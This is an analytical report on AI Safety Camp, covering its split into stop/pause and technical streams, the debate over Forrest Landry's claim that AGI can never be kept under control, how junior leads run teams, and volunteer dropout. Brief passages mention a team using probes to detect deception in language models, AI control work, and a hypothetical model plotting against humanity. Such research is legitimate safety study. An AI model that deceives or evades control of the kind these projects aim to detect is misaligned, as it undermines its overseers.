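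Either would take more time per proposal, at the stage when the organisers have the least time to spare. When AI Safety Camp raised the idea while preparing for AISC11, it asked donors for money to free up that time.

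## Openness to unconventional research and advocacy

Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp together in 2024, disagree about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe. Ellen thinks it is impossible, so he backs the stop/pause projects. Linsefors thinks people can probably solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend, but she isn't sure. They therefore split the camp into two streams, and each could accept projects into their own stream without the other's agreement.

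The split probably began with AISC8 in 2023, when the organisers called Ellen's half the "AI non-safety" stream. For AISC9, AI Safety Camp listed Ellen's projects under "To not build uncontrollable AI" and the rest under "Everything else". His stream is now called "Stop/Pause AI". Robert Kralisch took over the conceptual and technical stream when Linsefors stepped back.

In a comment on Ellen's appeal for AISC11, Linsefors supported all of his projects because she doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time, and said that listing them first on the website had been her idea. Ellen has more reservations about the technical stream. He told donors that he worried about projects that assume large AI models are simple to make safe, since alumni might end up helping companies with "safety-washing" (making dangerous systems look safe). In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful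 AI*, he also accused companies of using researchers in this way, but noted that his two colleagues still supported technical projects. The camp would probably host fewer of these projects if Ellen could veto them.

A weakness of independent acceptance is that organisers also lead projects. At AISC11, Ellen ran a writers' circle for people drafting critiques of how AI companies skip over safety failures, and unless a colleague stepped in, he approved his own proposal.

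### The growth of the stop/pause stream

| Edition | Stop/pause projects | All listed projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC9 (2024) | 4 or 5 | 29 | 14–17% |
| AISC10 (2025) | About 5 | 32 | About 16% |
| AISC11 (2026) | 8 to 10 | 27 | 30–37% |

The AISC9 list had four projects in Ellen's stream, though he later put the number at about five for both 2024 and 2025. The higher figure for AISC11 comes from AI Safety Camp, and the lower one is based on the assumption that the public list included every research project Kralisch accepted. The boundary between the streams is also unclear, since Joel Christoph's simulated market in training permits could belong to either. By either figure, stop/pause projects rose from about a sixth of the camp to about a third.

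Ellen told donors that demand was rising in both streams, but he also recruits for his own. In his appeal for AISC11, he wrote that, as an organiser, he was most excited about having more stop/pause projects. Outside the camp, he had helped start several efforts to slow AI down and had arranged $50,000 for a documentary maker. The growth of his stream is therefore only partial evidence of what newcomers want to work on.

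### Flyers, treaties and fluid interfaces

At AISC10, one team handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and, by its own account, talked to thousands of people. Its members also gave presentations and made short videos about the risks AI companies were taking. The project may have grown out of a video campaign that AI Safety Camp had advertised, which had no lead when applications opened. In the campaign's ads, each 30 seconds or a minute long, well-known people, AI experts and ordinary workers such as nurses would explain why they wanted to stop AI. Each ad would link to a regular call for recruits. Handing out flyers is a much smaller undertaking than trying to reach a million viewers a week, but volunteers can do it in their spare time.

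Stop AI, a nonviolent activist group, wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. At AISC11, a project lead called Yakko looked for organisers who would educate their local communities about the danger and mobilise them for nonviolent resistance. According to the project summary, nobody can have experimental evidence, before building superintelligence, that it will stay safe forever. This is true, but it is also true of any new technology. The more important claim, which most of the field would dispute, is that controlling such a system forever is as impossible as perpetual motion.

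Other stop/pause projects looked more like policy research. One AISC10 team wrote a course on legal weak points in the use of AI in high-stakes sectors, on the premise that companies deploy systems less recklessly when liability for harm is clear. The paper on pausing large training runs, which AI Safety Camp also advertised without a lead, would have covered runs larger than GPT-4's and possible choke points in the AI chip supply chain.

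Will Petillo's AISC11 project was also about a pause. His team planned to map the feedback loops that could lead governments to a treaty, and to show campaigners how their different roles fit together. Petillo chose a treaty as a focal point for working out what global coordination would require, without assuming it was the best goal.

A year earlier, Petillo had worked on a much more abstract project. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), his AISC10 team compared three ways of understanding a language model: as a tool, as an agent with goals, or as a simulator that imitates whatever might have produced a text. The team asked how well each view fits what models do, what it implies for alignment, and which kinds of training make one view more accurate than another. These questions matter for safety because people would look for different dangers in an agent than in a simulator.

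The strangest conceptual work came from a group of linked projects that Groundless (2025) advertised for AISC11. One of them, Autostructures, had already run at AISC10, where AI Safety Camp listed 16 people on it. Its team wanted AI to turn informal material into a formalism suited to each situation, whereas researchers usually have to fit their ideas into a fixed formal system, such as a particular kind of mathematical model. One group tried to extract structure from researchers' conversations, and another worked on a wiki that would explain the same result differently to different readers.

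Another Groundless project, AI 2037, explored the claim that AI systems will keep struggling to think and act coherently even as they become more intelligent. The project lead compared this to how current models still make silly errors. The claim is vague, but participants were supposed to turn it into specific bets and forecasts, which would let others show if it was wrong.

Volunteers for AISC11, an edition of AI Safety Camp, could campaign against AI as a technology that nobody can control, or help argue that it will be less coherent than people fear. They could also join a project led by Sean Herrington, who had been on Petillo's AISC10 team, to map the unstated assumptions behind predictions of human extinction and look for the smallest set that would be enough to support those predictions.

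### The argument for light selection

Linsefors defended this variety against the camp's critics while AISC9 was running. She thought there was a significant chance that the solution to alignment was something nobody had thought of yet, and that people explore only when they can follow their own ideas. She had changed her own mind about AI safety many times, in many directions, so she did not trust herself to pick the right approach for everyone else. She called this a "let's try everything" approach, but she talked to every lead in her stream to check that they had thought about AI risk and why their plan might help.

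This is a good argument for hosting many kinds of work, but a weaker one for accepting any particular project, since an organiser can be unsure which of ten approaches is best and still be fairly confident that an eleventh is confused. But a bad project at AI Safety Camp wastes only a few hundred hours of volunteers' time and very little money, whereas one at a full-time fellowship wastes much more, because fellows are paid and mentors are scarce.

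Linsefors also argued that participants are adults who can read the plans and decide for themselves. She told donors that even a poor choice may do participants some good, because many more people are interested in AI safety than there are openings, and they probably learn more from a mediocre project than they would on their own. But at least one participant told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing other things. Linsefors took this seriously, but said that she regularly met former participants who had found the camp useful. Her evidence is anecdotal, and people who thought the camp was a waste of time are less likely to stay in the field and meet her.

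Ellen told donors that this same openness was a reason to give. Those who were unsure how to make AI safe, or doubted that anyone would manage it in time, could support a program that starts "epistemically diverse initiatives", meaning projects whose leads start with different beliefs about the problem.

### Can newcomers judge the projects?

Chris Leong thinks the organisers expect too much of newcomers. In a comment on Ellen's appeal, he wrote that he would like the camp to filter projects more. He reasoned that requiring every project to have a strong theory of impact would teach participants to think about impact themselves, and he considers researchers with that skill much more valuable.

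Linsefors replied that the camp already requires a theory of impact that makes sense. However, a theory can make sense given its assumptions even if those assumptions are unlikely. Judging how likely they are takes knowledge of the field, which most applicants join the camp to get.

One AISC10 project shows the difficulty. The team wanted to build an "ideally virtuous" AI system, with virtue as part of its character instead of a set of rules. They surveyed people's moral judgements, generated more than 1,000 moral dilemmas and collected ratings of how virtuous different responses were. This is a reasonable way to study whether people agree about virtue. But before building even a first prototype, they wrote that developers should adopt their approach "to prevent the ultimate X-risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. An experienced researcher would see at once how far this goes beyond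 a survey, but a student on their first project might not.

Leong's point about information seems right, and the organisers could act on it without rejecting more projects. When they accept a plan they have doubts about, they could publish those doubts next to it and still let applicants decide. The closer questioning of assumptions planned for AISC12 would help if applicants can see some of the results.

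### Forrest Landry and the limits of control

Critics have worried most about an idea that Ellen promotes. Forrest Landry, whom Ellen describes as a polymath and former Pentagon engineer, argues that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. Here AGI means machinery autonomous enough to do all the work of maintaining itself. Ellen was sceptical when he first read a draft by Landry, and during a three-hour call he found some of the answers clear and others a "word salad". He eventually agreed. In a discussion under *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, he mentioned more than ten attempts to summarise Landry's arguments.

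The argument depends on natural selection. Factories today need people to run and supply them, so a factory that made its surroundings too deadly would shut down. AGI would not need people. Its components would keep changing as they learned and interacted, and the variants best at maintaining and spreading themselves would become more common. Machines need different conditions from humans, so they would change the environment to suit themselves and eventually kill everyone, even if no machine intended to.

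To prevent this, a control system would have to predict and correct the machines' effects on the world. Landry and Ellen argue that it would always miss too many. A more intelligent system needs more components, and the number of ways they can interact with each other and their surroundings grows faster than the number of components. Making the control system more intelligent would therefore add to the problem.

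Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, commented on one of Landry's essays that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Ellen replied that Christiano had picked out a statement of the conclusion, misunderstood it and dismissed the whole project. He asked critics to say which premise was false or which step did not follow, and complained that insiders were making quick judgements about an outsider's work.

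One critic defended Christiano, arguing that nobody should have to read Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics before pointing out warning signs. The critic had read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them reasonably coherent, but oddly worded and far too confident. Landry used terms such as "proof" in unusual senses, which made his claims hard to check. Ellen accepted part of this criticism, but said that he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof and that he and Landry now used the phrase "formal reasoning" instead.

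The critic also objected to the argument itself. Automated factories make errors all the time, but people and machines notice and correct them before they build up and kill everyone. Developers might also be able to arrange incentives so that harmless AI systems spread more easily than harmful ones. Ellen had a good answer to the factory example: factories are survivable partly because they depend on living workers, and AGI would remove that dependence. But this shows only that one safeguard would disappear, while the conclusion requires that all of them must fail.

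Ellen had concluded that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, could not contribute to long-term safety. Carl Shulman, another researcher who has debated Ellen, called this absurd. He argued that if researchers caught a model plotting against humanity, they could stop that plot and would have strong evidence for halting further development. Ellen answered that a doomsday device is still lethal if people have disabled only some of the ways it can kill. Even if Ellen is right about the long run, Shulman's point stands, because more time and better evidence would also help the people who want to stop AI.

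The dispute came up while the camp was raising money during AISC9. A critic cited Christiano's remark and asked whether Ellen could tell good research from crankery, which is part of an organiser's job. Ellen defended the argument but admitted that he should not have shared some of the posts about it. He wrote that they were not polished enough and guided readers poorly through the reasoning.

By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had granted $170,000 for the work, and it later added $135,000. Ellen's appeal for AISC11 lists both grants under a project from AISC7. Their total of $305,000 is more than a fifth of the $1.4 million that he says projects begun at the camp have raised. The fund evidently thought the question was worth pursuing, though funding the work doesn't mean it accepted the answer.

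Some of the work took place at AISC10, where Ellen led a small team with Landry as supervisor and Anders Sandberg, an established researcher, as research lead. They studied a "hashiness" model, named after cryptographic hash functions, in which a tiny change to the input scrambles the whole output. Each action an AGI might take either eventually kills people or doesn't. If the two kinds were neatly separated, a control system could avoid the deadly ones. If they were as thoroughly mixed as the outputs of a hash function, it could not tell them apart without working out every consequence.

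The team's summary was much more modest than Landry's conclusion. They called the project a first exploratory step and asked whether the resources needed to control a system grow steadily, exponentially, or with a sudden jump as it becomes more complex. They also left open whether there was a theoretical basis for controlling AI agents. A mathematician can work on these questions without accepting any of Landry's views.

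Even the critic who had read Landry's articles did not expect the joint work with Sandberg to be crankery. He predicted a result like Rice's theorem, the finding that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given interesting property. He thought such results were true but only slightly relevant to AI safety because their premises are too strong. Rice's theorem, for example, does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

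This history supports both sides of the debate about openness. Ellen cited the grant and Sandberg's six hours of discussion as reasons to take Landry seriously, though he offered them to people who, as he put it, "really want social proof". An idea can gain standing this way before anyone has shown it is correct. But Landry's argument now has a simple model that others can test, and without the camp and the grants it might have remained in long essays that few people were willing to read.

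A person can also reject Ellen's argument and still value his program. Lucius Bushnaq, an AISC6 participant, had debated the argument with Ellen and Landry and was not convinced. He said he liked and respected Ellen but could see why people used the word "crank" about this one subject. He later gave $5,500 to Ellen's appeal for AISC11.

### Advocacy and donors

Austin Chen, the donor who had asked about Linsefors's departure, was also hesitant to fund the stop/pause work. He disliked the polarisation he thought it introduced, and said that if he had to choose a side, he might well prefer to have AGI sooner. Ellen asked whether the polarisation came from the idea of stopping AI or from the way people campaigned for it. Ellen argued that slowing development would give alignment researchers more time, so they didn't need to treat campaigners as opponents.

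He is right in principle, and Linsefors holds both views without apparent difficulty. But Ellen also told donors that the organisers consider jobs at OpenAI "net negative" and have serious concerns about jobs at other companies building AGI. He suggested that some alumni's moves to OpenAI and DeepMind could be a reason not to donate. This is unusually candid for a fundraising appeal, but many newcomers to technical safety research hope to work at these companies.

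Campaigners also disagree about who their allies are. At AISC11, a lead called Finn wanted his team to contact and unite hundreds of people and groups opposed to various harms of AI, such as artists, teachers and religious leaders. Shulman had seen a problem with such alliances in his earlier exchange with Ellen. People worried about privacy or creators' pay tend to ask for measures specific to those worries, such as compensation for artists, and some of their best-known advocates dismiss the danger from AGI. A coalition could get much of what it asked for without slowing the most dangerous work.

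Ananthi Al Ramiah, who led the AISC11 project that Erik Leklem joined, started from a related concern. Her summary cited Anton Leicht, who criticizes plans for a mass AI safety movement and warns that such a movement could look manufactured, fall under the influence of powerful funders or make incoherent demands. The results of her team's survey experiments would help the other advocacy projects, whose leads mostly have to guess what persuades people.

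Some donors give to the camp because of its advocacy. AI Safety Camp reported that two of them earmarked a total of $15,000 for stop/pause projects. Leklem, commenting on Ellen's appeal for AISC12, wrote that he was donating partly to help shape discussion and action on slowing AI development in 2026. Nobody outside the camp can tell whether such gifts make up for the money it loses. Ellen has asked funders who decide against donating to tell him why, but few have done so publicly.

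## Why junior project leads can run teams, and where they fail

The lead of an AI Safety Camp team may never have supervised research before. The organisers accept this because experienced mentors are scarce. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an appeal from around the start of AISC9, they told donors that they look instead for thoughtful leads who could later become well-known researchers. Linsefors argued that once MATS has taken the best mentors and applicants, dozens of people could still mentor and hundreds would be worth mentoring. Her numbers are rough guesses, but the second is easy to believe because full-time programs accept only a small share of applicants.

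### Leading compared with mentoring

While answering a critic, Linsefors herself asked how projects could go well if inexperienced mentors lead inexperienced participants. She answered that directing one project you have planned yourself is much easier than general mentoring. Leads can mentor their members too, but it isn't their main job.

A project lead has to know only one question well, while a mentor has to help with whatever question a newcomer brings, even one outside the mentor's own work, and judge whether it is worth asking. Someone who has spent a year studying probes can direct three months of work on probes without being able to tell whether a stranger's idea in game theory is any good.

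Leading a camp team is easier than mentoring mainly on the intellectual side, because a lead still has to manage people. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* advises managers to adapt to each researcher, because researchers differ in their projects, their temperament, where they struggle and how much stress they can tolerate. It also recommends that anyone responsible for more than a handful of researchers keep a shared dashboard, so that support staff quickly notice who needs help. Members of a camp team all work on the same project, but they still differ in the other ways, and their lead has no support staff.

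One AISC10 team shows how much time close mentoring takes. According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), a collection of the teams' own summaries, Abram Demski gave a weekly talk on his research agenda and met each of his four students individually every week, with occasional cancellations. Two of them became co-authors of his paper. If every session lasted an hour, he spent five hours a week teaching, or half the time the camp asks of a lead, not counting preparation. Demski already knew the work thoroughly, but a junior lead would need many of the remaining hours to learn the material.

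### A lead's working week

AI Safety Camp expected project leads for AISC9 to propose a topic, guide the project, track milestones and change course when plans went wrong. They also did ordinary project work alongside their team. Each team had a coordinator, who made sure meetings were scheduled and asked people how their tasks were going. One person could do both jobs, but separating them helps a lead who knows the subject but is bad at organising.

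Early on, the lead has to divide the work, which is easiest when a member arrives with a skill the project needs. Marcel Mir joined an AISC9 team shortly after finishing a master's degree in technology law. The team was designing a simple technical way for AI developers to meet a European requirement to disclose their training data for copyright purposes. Mir's lead didn't have to train him for his role, which Mir described in a comment on Ellen's appeal for AISC11 as adapting the design to European copyright and data protection law and making the case for it.

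Other teams had to learn before they could divide the work. Lovkush Agarwal's AISC10 team wanted to automate some AI safety research. Its six members first studied an existing system, Sakana's AI Scientist, and split into three smaller teams only in the later weeks. On another AISC10 team, which studied how models represent concepts, the American members mostly did individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. This arrangement needs little coordination, but a lead who wants to be useful has to follow several projects at once, which is close to mentoring.

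The weekly call also puts pressure on the lead. Chris Leong wrote that the meeting several times led him to finish work he would otherwise have left for the next day.

Deciding when to cut scope is probably the hardest part for a beginner. A lead has to guess whether another two weeks will solve a problem, and people get better at this mostly by having been stuck before. Shivam Raval's AISC10 team handled it well. The team was interested in AI control, which looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Control experiments need a lot of software, so the team began with the smaller question of whether simple probes can detect deception in a language model. By mid-February it had submitted a workshop paper, with more than two months of the camp left. It ran further experiments and started building a control setting only at the end.

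An AISC10 team led by Alice Rigg ran two projects, and one of them stalled. That project investigated what information is contained in the errors of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The team got stuck training the more complicated tool it needed, so it wrote a proposal for how someone could continue. A second line of experiments was inconclusive. The team did complete its other project, a study of whether a model plans ahead when it writes code. Running two projects divides scarce hours, but it also meant that the team had a finished study when one project stalled.

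Some changes are larger. Lukasz Bartoszcze's team appeared on the AISC10 list under the title "Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World", but its summary describes a survey of representation engineering, a way of finding and editing concepts such as honesty inside a model. The summary doesn't explain the change. A survey suits people who work ten hours a week, since they can divide the reading and don't need an experiment to succeed, but it is less satisfying for anyone who joined to work on languages.

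Finally, a team may not finish its write-up before the camp ends. Most AISC8 teams were still working when they presented their results. Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, led a team with four members that reviewed what neuroscience has found about human values. At the end of the camp, the team still had papers to read and expected to need a few more months, although one member was about to publish a smaller piece on the difference between wanting something and liking it. So a first-time lead shouldn't feel too bad about running late. But members have promised their time only until April, and a lead who misses that date may have to finish alone.

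### Making up for inexperience

The organisers try to compensate for leads' inexperience with written plans, feedback before the start, and a rule that leads take an active part in the work.

The plan is meant to compensate for a lead's limited ability to improvise. An experienced researcher can start with a vague idea and adjust as results come in, while a beginner does better with steps worked out in advance. But a junior lead should still expect the plan to change, since even experts' plans do. Established mentors chose the topics for AISC6, and while that edition was running, Ellen wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* that at least half the teams had ended up exploring different angles from those their mentors had planned.

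Feedback is meant to catch a badly chosen question before anyone spends three months on it. The organisers seem to regard it as the most essential part of the camp. When they were nearly out of money, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) described in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* a minimal next edition in which they would get leads started during the first two and a half months. However, feedback is limited by the reviewer's knowledge of the subject, and an organiser who helps with projects on law, mathematics and neural networks can't know them all well. Linsefors said that with more staff the organisers could do more to help leads improve their projects.

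Linsefors thinks that leads' active involvement in their projects largely makes up for their lack of experience. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* requires leads to work on their projects themselves and to put in at least ten hours a week, like their team members. At AISC9, one person could still lead two projects, though the organisers advised against it.

It is the most convincing of these measures because it is the only one that continues after the project starts. Linsefors has described the organisers' involvement in accepted projects as very light, so a lead who runs into difficulty in February has to solve the problem with the team or seek help.

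### Leads' own accounts

Leong led the AISC10 project on AI systems that give wise advice. He had planned to build them by imitation learning, in which a model learns from examples of human behaviour. During the project he realised he should study wise advisers in general. He also decided he could contribute more by using his background in movement building to develop the topic as a field than by trying to make all the research progress himself. The project's scope was open, so this change probably disrupted his members' work very little. On a team with a fixed division of work, a lead who rethinks the project halfway through could leave people with nothing to do.

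Leong's team members also found valuable reading that he would have missed, which is an advantage of leading people who aren't much junior to you. He thought being a lead might have helped him get a place on the Cambridge ERA fellowship, but said he had no way of knowing.

Tristan Williams, who doubted he had the experience to lead at SPAR, credited the camp with letting him turn an idea into a real project. He sees it as a first step for people who are "well-read-but-not-experienced", because a more selective program can then judge them on a finished project. Two members of his team had been interested in AI safety without working on it and later made it their focus. At least one told him the project was a significant part of the reason.

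The two leads disagree about stipends. Williams had come to doubt that they make sense, whereas Leong wrote that his own had reduced his worries about money and let him concentrate. Leong also wanted stricter selection. Both were commenting on Ellen's fundraising appeal, where satisfied leads are much more likely to comment than leads whose teams fell apart.

Mir later led a team of his own. His name comes first on the AISC10 list for the course on legal weak points in the use of AI, and the first name is usually the lead's. At least four other people have gone from member to lead since AISC8, including Sean Herrington and Ananthi Al Ramiah, who both led projects at AISC11 after joining a team the year before. These leads at least know what it is like to be a member. They also carry habits, good or bad, from one edition to the next.

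### When the lead is missing

Nicholas Kees Dupuis led a large AISC8 team that explored how people could use language models to think better. He fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. His eleven members carried on, and several ran their own projects. One built a simulation of a research forum, where a model wrote the comments a post might receive. Another made a plug-in that asked writers questions to stimulate their thinking.

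The team's summary praises its members for going "above and beyond", but GPT-4 wrote most of it, so the praise is weak evidence, and the list of finished tools is better. The team could manage without much leadership because its work split into independent pieces that some members could run. Four beginners working on a single proof would have had a much harder time and might never have written a summary, so published outputs probably make leads look more reliable than they are.

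### Do beginners teach each other bad habits?

The main objection to junior leads is that nobody on the team may be able to recognise weak research. Members could spend three months on a poor question, learn to argue carelessly, and leave believing that this is how research works. Linsefors's distinction between leading and mentoring doesn't fully resolve this problem, because members learn from how their lead works even if the lead isn't trying to teach them.

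The best evidence in the camp's favour comes from *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, for which an independent alignment researcher interviewed some participants and mentors in early 2022. He was surprised by how little participants had valued the mentoring. Most mentors had put in few hours, so the teams made their own decisions, and the mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. If experienced mentors usually do only this much, a junior lead who works on the project every week could easily be more useful.

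But these participants came from the first five editions, and most had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment. Some teams now take complete beginners, who have more to learn from a mentor. The interviewer also noted that some people had picked poor projects and run into trouble. These findings suggest that experienced researchers help most when a team is choosing its question and less in the weeks afterwards. The camp therefore gives feedback at the right time, provided that the people giving it know enough.

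AISC6 gave the camp a chance to see what more involved mentors would add, but the results were unclear. Commenting on the interviews, Ellen reported that about three mentors were a little negative about mentoring a team and three were somewhat to very positive. About two participants seemed likely to keep working with their mentors. This shows how the mentors felt, but very little about what participants learned. Ellen guessed that closer mentoring would probably produce more useful research along established lines, but make a team less likely to find something fundamentally new.

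A senior lead can also have access that a junior lead can't gain by working harder. Koen Holtman's AISC8 team drafted text for the safety standards that accompany the European Union's AI Act. Holtman could put the text forward himself because he sat on the committee writing those standards. A student with equally good drafts would first have had to find a committee member to put them forward.

Jeremy Gillen's AISC8 project gives some support to both sides. His team of six set out to study variations on quantilizers, which limit how hard an AI system pursues a goal in case the goal is slightly wrong, but spent most of their time on the philosophy of agents and on toy examples. A researcher whose work they had cited judged their post slightly worse than his own, which had taken him nine weeks and which he considered not quite good enough to publish. He estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks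 on theirs. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15. He replied that they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning, and that working part-time had been difficult.

Two years later, Benjamin Kolb, who had been on Gillen's team, was listed first on an AISC10 project on the same subject. This time the team built practical versions of quantilizers and tested them. It struggled to find suitable test settings and settled for two, and its methods did better than the standard approach in both. Kolb may have learned a lot elsewhere in the meantime, and we can't tell from one person's progress what happens to most members. Still, the organisers hope that first projects with modest results will be followed by better-defined ones from people who learned from them, as happened here.

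Members can also correct their lead. Before AISC8, Paul Bricman had tried to train a language model to reason better by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. The three members of his team examined whether winning a debate is a good sign of seeking the truth, and the team found fundamental problems with his original proposal. Correcting a lead this way requires members who know enough to object and a lead who is willing to listen, and the organisers can't guarantee either.

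Doctoral students often train undergraduates in university laboratories too, but a professor has usually approved the question, sees the results and can step in when the doctoral student is out of their depth. SPAR keeps some of this protection by making junior graduate students stay close to their own research. AI Safety Camp checks the lead's judgement much less once the work begins, so the success of student supervisors in a laboratory would be weak evidence that the camp's arrangement works.

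Peer review could provide some of the missing supervision. Ellen doesn't think the camp should aim for prestigious venues, and points out that most of the AI safety research people now consider groundbreaking first appeared without peer review. The researcher who criticised the post by Gillen's team replied that review is a basic check that work is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard. For a team without an experienced supervisor, he has the better argument, because reviewers may be the only experts who read its work closely. Besides Raval's workshop paper, an AISC10 team studied how language models use punctuation and submitted the work to AAAI, a large AI conference. A submission deadline also gives a lead a reason to stop adding experiments and finish the draft.

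## Attrition and coordination in volunteer teams

A project plan depends on hours that volunteers have only promised. In a hypothetical team of five, including the lead, each person promises ten hours a week for 13 weeks, or 650 hours in total. If one person leaves after the fourth week, the team loses their remaining 90 hours. A one-hour weekly call takes another 56 hours of the members' time, five a week before the departure and four a week after. That leaves 504 hours for the project, or about 39 a week. One full-time person would work roughly as much, but here four or five people share the work and have to keep track of what the others are doing.

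Beginners also need time to learn the subject. If all five spend their first two weeks reading, except during calls, that uses another 90 hours and leaves 414.

### How many hours to ask for

At AISC9's minimum of five hours a week, the same team would commit 325 hours and lose 45 to the departure and 56 to calls, leaving 224. Halving the commitment cuts the usable time by more than half because each call still takes an hour.

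AI Safety Camp asked participants for at least ten hours a week at AISC8, five at AISC9, and ten again at AISC10 and AISC11. It told AISC10 applicants that joining a team meant "a promise to spend 10 or more hours per week" on its project. The organisers don't seem to have explained either change. Participants' average satisfaction with their own productivity was 3.50 out of 5 at AISC8 and 3.48 at AISC9, which doesn't suggest that the lower minimum did much harm. But many people at AISC9 may have worked more than the minimum, and people who promised five hours may also have expected less of themselves.

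Other remote programs ask for similar amounts of time. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lets newcomers choose between five and 20 hours a week, and *Mentor*, a recruiting notice for the same program, gives a typical range of two to ten hours for mentors. Apart Research's *Follow the Lab Agreement*, a set of rules for its research teams, requires members to have at least ten hours a week available, on the grounds that teams that put in more time have produced stronger work. This is probably true, though part of the reason may be that people give more time to a project that is going well.

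### How many people leave

Neither AI Safety Camp nor SPAR appears to publish a dropout rate. The closest figures are in AI Safety Camp's statistics, which list 122 team members "joining camp" and 108 "leaving camp" for AISC9. "Leaving camp" almost certainly means still being there at the end, because the same document counts about 402 people as having left, out of roughly 520 who joined the first ten editions, and the camp can't have lost three-quarters of its participants halfway.

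On this reading, 14 of 122 members (11%) dropped out. The 122 excludes four late applicants who joined projects. If the 108 who remained include them, the dropout rate rises to 14%. The true rate could be higher still, because the organisers had stopped separating members from external collaborators, who help a team without joining it. AISC9 paid stipends, so an edition without them might lose more people.

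AISC10 has no usable attrition figure. Its statistics show 108 people at the end, but this number and all the feedback scores are identical to the previous year's, and according to a note, some fields still need filling in. For AISC4, which lasted only ten days, the organisers noted one early dropout among 24 participants.

Even an attrition rate of 11% matters a good deal to small teams. If each of five people has an 11% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves is about 44%. If each has a 14% chance, it is about 53%. So the departure in the illustration is an ordinary event that a lead should plan for.

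More people drop out between being accepted and starting. The table covers the online editions designed as part-time programs, so it omits AISC7, which took place in person.

| Edition | Accepted or invited | Started | Lost before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC5 | 23 | 22 | 4% |
| AISC6 | 49 | 45 | 8% |
| AISC8 | 81 | 65 | 20% |
| AISC9 | 156 | 122 | 22% |
| AISC10 | 173 | 156 | 10% |

Linsefors's count of 192 people selected for AISC10 would put that edition's loss at 19%. Some of these people probably found a job or a better program between November and January. Losing someone then is much less harmful than losing them in February, since the lead may still have time to call another applicant and nobody's work depends on that person yet.

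Whole projects fail as well. Five were cancelled at AISC9. If each had started with about four members, that would be about 20 people, more than the 14 who went missing, so some may have moved to other teams. Moving was probably hard, since AISC9 participants rated their likelihood of asking a teammate for help at 4.1 out of 5, but only 2.5 for someone on another team. At AISC4, the rating for someone on another team was 3.3.

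The feedback forms also give a more favorable picture than they used to, because a smaller share of participants fill them in, and those who drop out are unlikely to do so. All 20 participants at the first camp returned a form, compared with 44 at AISC9, where 122 members had started.

### Where the hours go

A volunteer's job or degree comes first. The camp runs from January to April, when many students have exams, and volunteers lose no pay or grades if they miss a week. Part-time work is also easier to disrupt than full-time work. A full-time fellow who loses two days to a sick child still has three working days that week, while a volunteer who does all ten hours at the weekend may lose the whole week's work.

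People also promise more time than they have. The camp limits people to one team for this reason, though they can still help other teams informally. SPAR has had no official limit on the number of projects, but if someone's accepted projects add up to more than 30 hours a week, an organiser asks whether they can manage it.

Time zones reduce the hours a team can share. For a team with members in San Francisco, Warsaw and Bangalore, a January call at 8 am in San Francisco falls at 5 pm in Warsaw and 9:30 pm in Bangalore, which is tolerable for everyone. For a fourth member in Sydney, it would be 3 am. The local times also shift during the camp, because American clocks go forward in early March, European clocks go forward three weeks later and Indian clocks don't change. Between calls, a question sent from Bangalore in the morning may not get an answer from California until evening, so a question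 and one follow-up can take two days.

How much a dropout disrupts a team depends on the work. Konstantinos Krampis's AISC11 project aimed to find recurring patterns in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a language model contribute to its answer. According to the plan AI Safety Camp published, the team would collect the graphs automatically, simplify them, look for patterns, and test those patterns by intervening in the model. Each step needs the output of the one before. If the person collecting the graphs drops out in week four, their teammates can practise on a few made by hand, but they can't do the real analysis until someone takes over.

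At the other extreme, members of Ellen's writers' circle in the same edition worked on their own long articles and gave each other comments, so when someone left, the others lost a reader.

### Research on distance and volunteering

Judith and Gary Olson gave the classic account of this difference in *Distance Matters* (2000), a review of more than ten years of field and laboratory studies. They argued that remote groups do best when members already share a lot of background knowledge, can do their parts without constant discussion (loosely coupled work), and are ready both to collaborate and to use the technology. Video calls have improved enormously since 2000, but strangers from law, mathematics and software engineering still start with little shared background, and better video doesn't reduce the dependencies between tasks.

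In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied how distance affected professional scientists working on 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with lead investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, whereas projects that spanned more disciplines did about as well as the rest. Meeting in person reduced the harm somewhat. Their 2007 study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, found a similar pattern in 491 projects. Teams spread over more universities did less to coordinate, which explained their poorer results.

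These were observational studies, so a harder research question could account for both the extra universities and the poorer results. The projects were also large and funded, and many of the people on them had offices next to some of their colleagues. Every member of a camp team works alone, but the team has only a handful of people and one modest question. The result about disciplines is encouraging for a camp that puts lawyers and engineers on the same team. The result about coordination suggests that a lead shouldn't cut the weekly call just because hours are short.

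Dropout looks worse in research on unpaid online work. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (2015), Henry Sauermann and Chiara Franzoni followed about 100,000 volunteers in seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps scientists with tasks such as classifying images. Most took part only once and did little, and a small minority did most of the work.

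The camp loses far fewer people than that because a camp member has written an application, usually had an interview, and has a few teammates who expect them on the next call, whereas a Zooniverse volunteer can start within minutes and stop without anyone noticing. Effort is probably still uneven among camp members, though less so. A member who attends every call and does two hours of work a week counts as having completed the camp.

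### What the remedies cost

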